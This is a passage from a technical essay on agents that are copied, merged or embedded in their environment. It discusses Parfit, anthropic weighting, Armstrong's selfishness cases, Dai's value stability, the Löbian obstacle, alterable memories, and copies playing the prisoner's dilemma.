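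Frequent merging also makes descent less selective. Parfit imagines beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Eventually, everyone alive may be descended from everyone who was alive at some earlier date. In a population of 1,000, this could happen in as little as ten years, since the number of one individual's descendants can double each year and 2^10 is 1,024. A being that cared equally about all its descendants would by then care about everybody. Parfit would let concern fade with distance, because more distant descendants share fewer memories, intentions and character traits with their ancestor. A designer who followed him would have to specify how quickly concern fades.

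Descent does exclude lookalikes. Parfit's mental continuity includes a causal connection, and the stranger's program has none with the original.

### Counting or averaging over programs of the same kind

A utility function that counts every program of the same kind does not have to trace where any of them came from, but it values the stranger's program as much as a copy. It also ranks a merger below two successful copies, because a merger leaves one program where there were two. Leuenberger's weighting by description length does not depend on ancestry either, nor does infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory that assigns value to computations wherever they run.

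The designer still has to define "the same kind". On Tuesday morning the copies are identical, but once one has received 1 and the other 0, their memories differ. A test for exact matches would therefore stop grouping them together as soon as their rewards differed. A looser test would have to specify how much two programs can differ, and would probably include more unrelated programs.

Averaging over programs of the same kind treats the agent as if it could be any of them. A split then halves the effect of each copy's reward, a merger restores it, and a lookalike dilutes it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives an example against the idea that equal weights follow from the copies' ignorance of which one they are. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person, keeps them unconscious for a year and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy receives food in proportion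 to its number, so the copies wake up with very different masses. Each has to bet on its number before it can find out how heavy it is.

To maximise their total winnings, the copies should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If each copy's winnings are instead weighted by its mass, and the copy with the 10 is more than twice as heavy as a copy with a 1, they should all bet on 10. The copies have the same evidence in both cases. They behave as if they had different beliefs about which copy they are, but only the way of adding up the winnings has changed. The designer also chooses the equal weights in the average.

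The average also depends on when the designer takes it. An anthropic Markov decision process models a population of robots whose actions can multiply them. Each robot remembers its own path, and the value of a policy is the discounted reward that a random robot remembers at some late time. In one example, an action sends each robot to a left or right state with equal probability. Two thirds of the robots will remember having gone left if they then double everyone in the left state, but only one third will if they double everyone in the right state.

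Suppose we add to this example that going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings nothing. In a large population, doubling the robots on the left raises the average remembered reward from 1/2 to 2/3, although no robot has earned anything more. Orseau's copy-centred agent would gain nothing from this, because it averages rewards when they arrive, not when someone later remembers them.

### Two kinds of selfishness

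"Selfish" is ambiguous even when there is no conflict between two existing copies. In one of Armstrong's cases, a coin toss determines how many people come into existence. If it lands heads, there is only one, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. If it lands tails, there are both. The two are identical apart from their names and don't know which they are. Everyone who exists can buy a coupon for £X that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and they all make the same decision. Armstrong compares two ways in which Sleeping Beauty could be selfish:

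| World | Probability | Value if she is physically selfish | Value if she is psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −X | −X |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − X | 1 − X |

The physically selfish agent cares only about one particular body. Her expected value is 1/2 − 3X/4, so she buys the coupon at any price below about 67p. The psychologically selfish agent also cares about an identical person who exists instead of her, though not about one who exists alongside her. Her expected value is 1/2 − X, so she pays at most 50p.

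Both kinds of agent ignore the other copy when both exist, so each would disagree with its copy about h and h′. Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. He would also derive a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences, instead of taking the usual approach of deriving its preferences from a theory of identity.

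### Whether selfishness should survive copying

Another possible reply to the two-history argument is that a good theory does not need to represent both copies' preferences, because the copies should not have them. Dai's essay supports a version of this reply. It lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own percepts, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility depends on the world and contains a fixed, detailed description of the agent.
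- It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Percept-based agents and changing agents are unstable, in that they would rather have a different utility function. Dai's example is the counterfactual mugger, a reliable predictor who tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the mugger pays a larger sum, but only to agents that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent would want to be one that pays, but once the coin lands tails, both kinds refuse.

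Copying exposes the same instability, as it did for the egoist that wanted to become another kind of agent before being copied. If the office program has changing values, then on Monday it cares about both future copies and prefers *share*. On Tuesday, once each computer has displayed its number, the copy on the old computer no longer cares about the other copy, so it would choose *keep*.

Deciding on Monday to be generous would not be enough. Parfit notes that a man torn between duty and desire cannot solve the problem by dividing into one successor who would do his duty and another who would do as he likes, because the successor assigned to duty will face the same dilemma. The office program would have to rewrite its values before the technician arrives. If it fixed them on Monday, it would permanently care about everyone who shares Monday's observations, including both copies, an exact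 lookalike, and presumably a merged program that still has Monday's memories.

The result depends on when the program fixes its values. If each copy waits until it has seen its number, the copy on A will fix values that favour A and the copy on B will fix values that favour B, which makes their conflict over h and h′ permanent. Dai suggests that a human might prefer to rewind such changes instead of freezing them, but someone who rewound to before their first observation would not be selfish at all. The essay does not decide between freezing and rewinding.

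Parfit goes further and argues that the principle of self-interest has no force of its own. A person can aim at what they actually want, or at what is best for everyone. In his view, the fact that a future experience will be theirs gives them no further reason to care about it. If he is right, the formula's inability to express "mine" is not a serious defect. But his argument does not show that the copy on A is mistaken in preferring h, because h may be what it wants.

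### Finding the agent in a history

Every replacement for "mine" except a fixed location requires a way to find the agent's later patterns. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay, classifies utility functions by whether they depend on the environment, the agent's internal states, its observations or its actions. It assumes a boundary between agent and environment, but in Orseau and Ring's setting that boundary must first be found in the history.

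Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, represent agents as patterns in space and time. A pattern specifies the values of certain cells at certain time steps, so a glider's entire life is one pattern, and half a glider together with an unrelated cell fifty steps later is another. To exclude such combinations, someone has to choose an "entity-set", which lists the patterns that count as entities. Biehl and Polani treat the choice of entity-set as largely independent and define actions and perceptions relative to it.

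Because each pattern includes its location, two exact copies are two different patterns. If patterns also include the time before the copying, there are at least three candidates: the original followed by the copy on A, the original followed by the copy on B, and the original followed by both. The definition of a pattern allows all three, so the entity-set has to determine whether the agent is one of the two overlapping programs in Lewis's description or a single program that branches.

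*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) examines one criterion for choosing entities, complete local integration. Roughly, a pattern passes if it is more probable as a whole than if its parts occurred independently, however it is divided into parts. Neither work applies this test to copied programs, but the result is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a program that passes the test has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on computer A, and whatever is on A is always copied exactly to computer B. The chance of finding the program on both is then one in a million, instead of one in a trillion if the computers were independent. The pair therefore passes the test, as does each copy, whereas two identical programs that arise independently do not pass as a pair.

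This criterion therefore distinguishes copies from lookalikes without any record of who copied what. But it returns the copy on A, the copy on B and the pair, and does not indicate whose reward should count.

Exact copies also cause trouble for Biehl and Polani's definition of action. An entity acts if a different entity could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and been different at the next step. The idea is that nothing in the surroundings could have predicted what the entity would do. But the surroundings of the copy on A include the copy on B. If the two match in every possible history and the world follows deterministic rules, the state of B fixes the state of A and therefore what A will do next. Neither copy then acts in the intended sense, although each might have acted if it had been alone. (Biehl and Polani do not discuss this case.)

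Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from the preferences instead. His world is a grid of cells that follows fixed rules, and he calls any finite set of cells with particular values a structure. To find out what a structure wants, he asks which goal would best explain someone's decision to put it there:

P(u | structure) ∝ P(structure | u) · P(u)

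Here P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure at this place and time to maximise u, and P(u) is higher for simpler goals. Orseau and Ring look for the best program for a given utility function, while Oesterheld reasons from the program to the utility function.

His reason for including the time step in the evidence closely resembles the two-history argument. A structure already includes the location of its cells, but without the time step, identical structures at different times would have the same utility function over histories. A structure could not then care about its own happiness without also caring about the happiness of every identical structure at another time.

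For two exact copies, Oesterheld's method can therefore return two different utility functions. If a program that tries to maximise "my register" runs on A, it is a good choice for someone who wants a high number on A, and likewise for B. The method translates the same indexical instruction into two preferences about the world, one for each copy. This avoids the conflict over h and h′ by giving up the assumption that both copies share a utility function.

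The conflict returns when Oesterheld combines the preferences. He adds up the utilities of all structures at all times because he wants to formalise an ethical theory that counts everyone's preferences. If each copy cares only about its own register, h and h′ both have a total of 1, so the theory ranks them equally.

The sum also includes far more than two structures. The copy on A together with one neighbouring cell is a structure, and so is the copy with a few cells missing. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures having mostly constant utility functions, which do not affect any comparison, but he concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. His method also doesn't connect a structure at one step with a structure at the next. It can assign preferences to Monday's program and to each of Tuesday's copies, but it does not identify either copy as Monday's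 program.

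## What a copy can know and how copies choose together

Oesterheld's method, like Orseau and Ring's formula, is for someone who views the world from outside. A running program has to decide using only what is in its memory, and if it has copies, their decisions may affect it too. Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference by scoring programs from outside, but this doesn't cover how a program should reason about its successors or copies.

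### Trusting a successor

Fallenstein and Soares replied in 2014 that self-reference returns as soon as a program has to evaluate its own next version. Their program departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

Suppose the program is considering whether to install a successor with the same design. The program may be unable to work out what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will depart from its default only if the successor has a proof. To approve the successor, the program therefore needs to trust that any statement the successor can prove is true.

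A program cannot safely have this principle if its successor uses the same mathematical theory. The principle, applied to the statement 0 = 1, implies that the theory never proves a contradiction. But a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A program that uses standard set theory therefore cannot approve even an obviously safe successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, who proved a sharper version of the theorem.

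Adding the principle as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. It also permits the reasoning by which the program kept leaving the button for its next version to press, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. A program limited to standard set theory does press the button, because it cannot justify waiting. Any way around the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox.

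Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In one, each version uses a stronger theory than its successor does, which allows it to trust the successor's proofs. A program that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The other uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one reliable, but only for certain statements. These include claims that something holds at every time step, such as that the AI never destroys the world, provided a computer can check each step. This allows any number of rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares still consider the problem open.

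Fallenstein and Soares don't discuss copies, but they treat a program that leaves its code unchanged as one that rewrites itself into an identical program. Making an exact copy should therefore run into the same obstacle as rewriting. Copies also create a problem that trusting the logic would not solve. Suppose the office program's goal is to raise "the register on this machine". A proof that its copy finds on the new computer is about the new computer's register, so even if the proof is valid, the original program has no reason to favor the result. Fallenstein and Soares's agents avoid this problem because their expected utility is defined in the language of set theory, which has no word for "this".

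### Learning about the world from a block of memory

Hibbard objects that the framework has no method for learning ρ, which represents the universe we live in. A standard agent can estimate what kind of environment it is in from its record of actions and observations, but in Orseau and Ring's formula, actions and observations have merged into the agent. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

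In the 2013 MIRI interview, a year before Hibbard's book, Orseau replied to people who found the framework too difficult that they should blame the real world. This answers only part of the objection. The complexity of the real world explains why nobody can write down ρ accurately, but a program also needs a method for improving its estimate. The measure gives higher scores to programs that have one, such as a greenhouse program that logs temperatures in its block of memory and uses the log to make better forecasts, but it doesn't help anyone find the method.

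Soares gives an example of why standard methods are hard to adapt. Suppose a more practical version of AIXI considers only environments that need at most t steps of computing per turn. This learner needs more than t steps per turn to run through them all, so the world that contains it does too. That world is therefore not among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner assigns zero probability to its own existence.

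Soares adds that it is unclear what it means for an environment to contain a given algorithm, or how to score a learner that can build itself new sensors. Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns a model of itself from its history and uses that model to judge whether more computing power would help. This agent can learn because it has ordinary observations and actions, which Orseau and Ring removed.

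### Memories that the environment can rewrite

A program that learns from its records also needs those records to be accurate. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring assume that the environment can alter an agent's memory of past actions and observations, but not its code.

An agent can detect some alterations by checking the recorded actions against its own policy. If it would never have taken one of them, the record is false. But an environment can easily avoid leaving such evidence. It lets the agent run for a while, deletes the second half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation and continues from there. The agent would have taken every action in the record, so the check finds nothing wrong, and the environment can repeat this for as long as the interaction lasts.

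Anyone with Monday's backup of an office program could ask the program a question, restore the backup and then ask a different question. The program would remember only the second question. As Orseau and Ring note, the environment may learn more from the agent than the agent can detect.

A reliable clock would reveal that entries were missing from an agent's record, but not that someone had replaced them. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still deceive a reinforcement learner any number of times. In some environments the learner's behaviour eventually becomes predictable, and the environment can then compute a false record that matches it. They expect the knowledge-seeking agent to be much harder to deceive, because its actions never become predictable. An environment could alter this agent's record only finitely many times without contradicting the agent's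 policy.

They also prove that an agent with an alterable memory may need to act at random. In their example, the environment records the agent's second action. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for repeating that one. As long as the agent has received no reward, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state before each action. A deterministic agent always acts the same way from the same memory state, so it repeats its second action forever and earns 0.

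Orseau and Ring give the average reward of an agent that chooses uniformly at random among |A| possible actions as 1/|A|, and Hibbard repeats this figure. But Orseau and Ring's stated rule gives 1 − 1/|A|, because every action except one earns the reward. The two figures are equal when there are two actions, and under either one the random agent does better than every deterministic agent.

The deterministic agent fails for the same reason that the two greenhouse copies both switched on their heaters. When a program has the same memory at two different steps, it is like two copies of itself at different times, and without randomness it must act the same way at both steps.

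An agent that knows its memory may be false cannot even be sure how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the following probability for finding itself with memory m:

P(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ

The first sum runs over all environments q, each with a prior weight w(q). The second runs over the time steps at which q produces the memory m, with weights γₜ that favour earlier steps. Γ is the total of all these weights.

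By this rule, a memory is evidence for environments in which it occurs often. To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose a program considers two hypotheses equally likely: that a technician restores the same memory every day, and that this memory occurs only on the third day. If the days have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the memory has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. The program should therefore favour the first by 8 to 1. Orseau's later estimate of an agent's current slot treats places in a similar way.

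The calculation is harder for an agent that acts. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do at the next step. At that step it will not know what came before, so it has to consider every past that could have led there. Those pasts include its own earlier choices, and working out how probable those choices were requires the same calculation. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely. This makes the probability well defined but ignores what the agent knows about its own policy. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

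### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Copies can also benefit from being unable to act differently from each other. Suppose a program copies itself and the two copies play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The analysis of this case is not from the literature. In ordinary game theory, each player should defect, because defecting gets a player more points whatever the other does. But here the designer chooses one initial program, and that program determines both moves.

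If each copy finds its number in its memory, the program can assign a different move to each. If the copies have identical memories, their moves can differ only if they toss coins. The table shows the best program in both cases for three utility functions. (The designer would have to rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which would not affect the rankings.)

| What the utility function returns | Best program if the copies know their numbers | Score | Best program if they do not | Score |
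|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the payoffs | Both cooperate | 6 | Both cooperate | 6 |
| Copy 1's payoff | Copy 1 defects, copy 2 cooperates | 5 | Both cooperate | 3 |
| The higher payoff | One defects, the other cooperates | 5 | Each cooperates with probability 2/3 | 3.67 |

When only copy 1's payoff counts and the copies know their numbers, copy 2 cooperates and gets 0 so that copy 1 can defect and get 5. When the copies do not know their numbers, both cooperate, even though the utility function still ignores copy 2's payoff. Copy 1 cannot take advantage of copy 2, because any instruction that made copy 1 defect would also make copy 2 defect.

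Choosing at random does not help copy 1 here. If each copy cooperates with probability p, copy 1's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. But if a lone defector got 8 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 6p − 4p². The best program would then cooperate with probability 3/4, and copy 1's expected payoff would be 3.25.

The copies may also have unreliable information about which is which. Suppose the numbers they are given are correct with probability q and otherwise swapped. If the copy given number 1 defects and the copy given number 2 cooperates, the actual copy 1 gets 5q on average. This is better than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation only if q is above 0.6.

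A designer could instead program each copy to maximise its own payoff and treat the other's move as fixed. Both copies would then defect, for a total payoff of 2. This program is not the best under any of the three utility functions, so even a designer who cares only about copy 1 should not program every copy to maximise its own payoff in this way.

### A twin that the program did not create

The calculation is harder if the other player is a twin that the program did not create. Suppose two laboratories each write a program without contacting each other, and the two programs then play the same game. One of the designers wants only their own program's payoff to count and is choosing between a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The two laboratories train their staff in the same way, so they often write the same program. (This case and its numbers are also not from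 the literature.)

To calculate V(π₁), the designer needs to know how likely each outcome is given π₁. The designer can condition on π₁, treating the program in the designer's own block as evidence about everything else, including the other laboratory's program. The designer can instead intervene, imagining that someone puts π₁ in the block and that nothing else changes except as a result.

Suppose that whichever program one laboratory writes, the other writes the same one 90% of the time. If the designer conditions on π₁, the cooperating program is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the defecting one 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If the designer intervenes, the other laboratory's program has the same chance of cooperating whatever the designer writes. If that chance is one half, the cooperating program is worth 1.5 and the defecting one 3.

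The defecting program is always better if the designer intervenes. If the designer conditions, the cooperating program is better when the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Intervening and conditioning give the same answer for copies that a program makes itself, because putting π₁ in the block produces those copies.

If the designer adds up the payoffs of both programs, the cooperating program wins under both methods, by 5.9 to 2.3 with conditioning and by 5.5 to 3.5 with intervention. In this game, the two methods therefore select different programs only if the designer gives one program's payoffs more weight than the other's.

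Orseau and Ring do not say whether a designer should condition on π₁ or vary it while the rest of the world stays the same. They write ρ as an ordinary conditional probability, which suggests conditioning, but they also attribute genuine choice to the programmers, which suggests varying π₁ alone. They mention that one could ask which environments are most likely to have generated a given set of bits, but leave the question open. A designer who conditions on π₁ needs an answer, because the bits in one laboratory are evidence about the bits in the other only if the same kind of process produced both.

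Soares raises a similar question about a single program. If an agent and its environment are both deterministic, the agent will produce only one output, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it produced a different one. AIXI does not have this problem, because it can run each possible environment on each possible sequence of actions.

### Agents that predict their own actions

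The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe condition on their own actions. When such an agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, just as it does when it receives a percept, so its action becomes evidence about other agents. This is a form of evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory treats actions as interventions. Meulemans and colleagues prefer conditioning partly because it can lead to cooperation and partly because today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

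One of their examples is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent has conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy. A standard agent would defect. Their agent cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same move. This cooperation is selfish, since each agent counts only the rewards in its own percepts.

With the payoffs used above, the agent would not need to be certain that its opponent is a copy for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose it thinks its opponent is equally likely to be an exact copy or a stranger who tosses a coin, and its own move does not change this estimate. Their moves will then match 75% of the time, so cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 2. The agent might also suspect a similarity without proof. Meulemans and colleagues show that simpler universes tend to contain similar agents, since a program that describes two similar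 agents can reuse part of the description. An agent that favours simple universes therefore starts out somewhat expecting others to resemble it.

Their theory covers copies that are separate players from the start, each with its own history, but not one agent that becomes two. For the office program, someone would therefore still have to specify which computer's percept comes next.

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI whose only change is that it also predicts its own actions. This "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. Like Meulemans and colleagues' agent, it treats its own actions as evidence. But joint AIXI's choices are not computable, so no program it considers describes its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

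Wyeth and Hutter find that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the action before it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts so far tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps this probability above some fixed positive level. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to 1 at each step solves the problem for all deterministic environments, but it is unknown whether this helps in random environments. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of these sequences itself.

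Their example involves only one agent, which counts the rewards in its own percepts, but it is also relevant to copies. An agent that repeatedly plays against an exact twin, and sees the twin's move after each round, also receives percepts that repeat its own actions. In the worst case, a self-predicting agent could therefore fail to learn from experience that its opponent always makes the same move it does. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the underlying problem by constructing a set of universes, some of which contain their own agents.

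In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues replace reward with a measure they call interactivity. It compares how hard an agent's future behaviour is to describe with and without knowledge of its past:

Interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, and so does one whose behaviour is random. The environment may also send the agent a reward, but interactivity does not depend on it.

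Lewandowski and colleagues define interactivity for one agent in one region of the environment and do not consider copies. Suppose two copies in separate regions receive the same inputs and behave identically. Each has the same interactivity, so adding their scores would give twice one copy's score. But treating the pair as a single agent would give almost the same score as one copy alone, because describing the same behaviour twice takes only a few more bits than describing it once.
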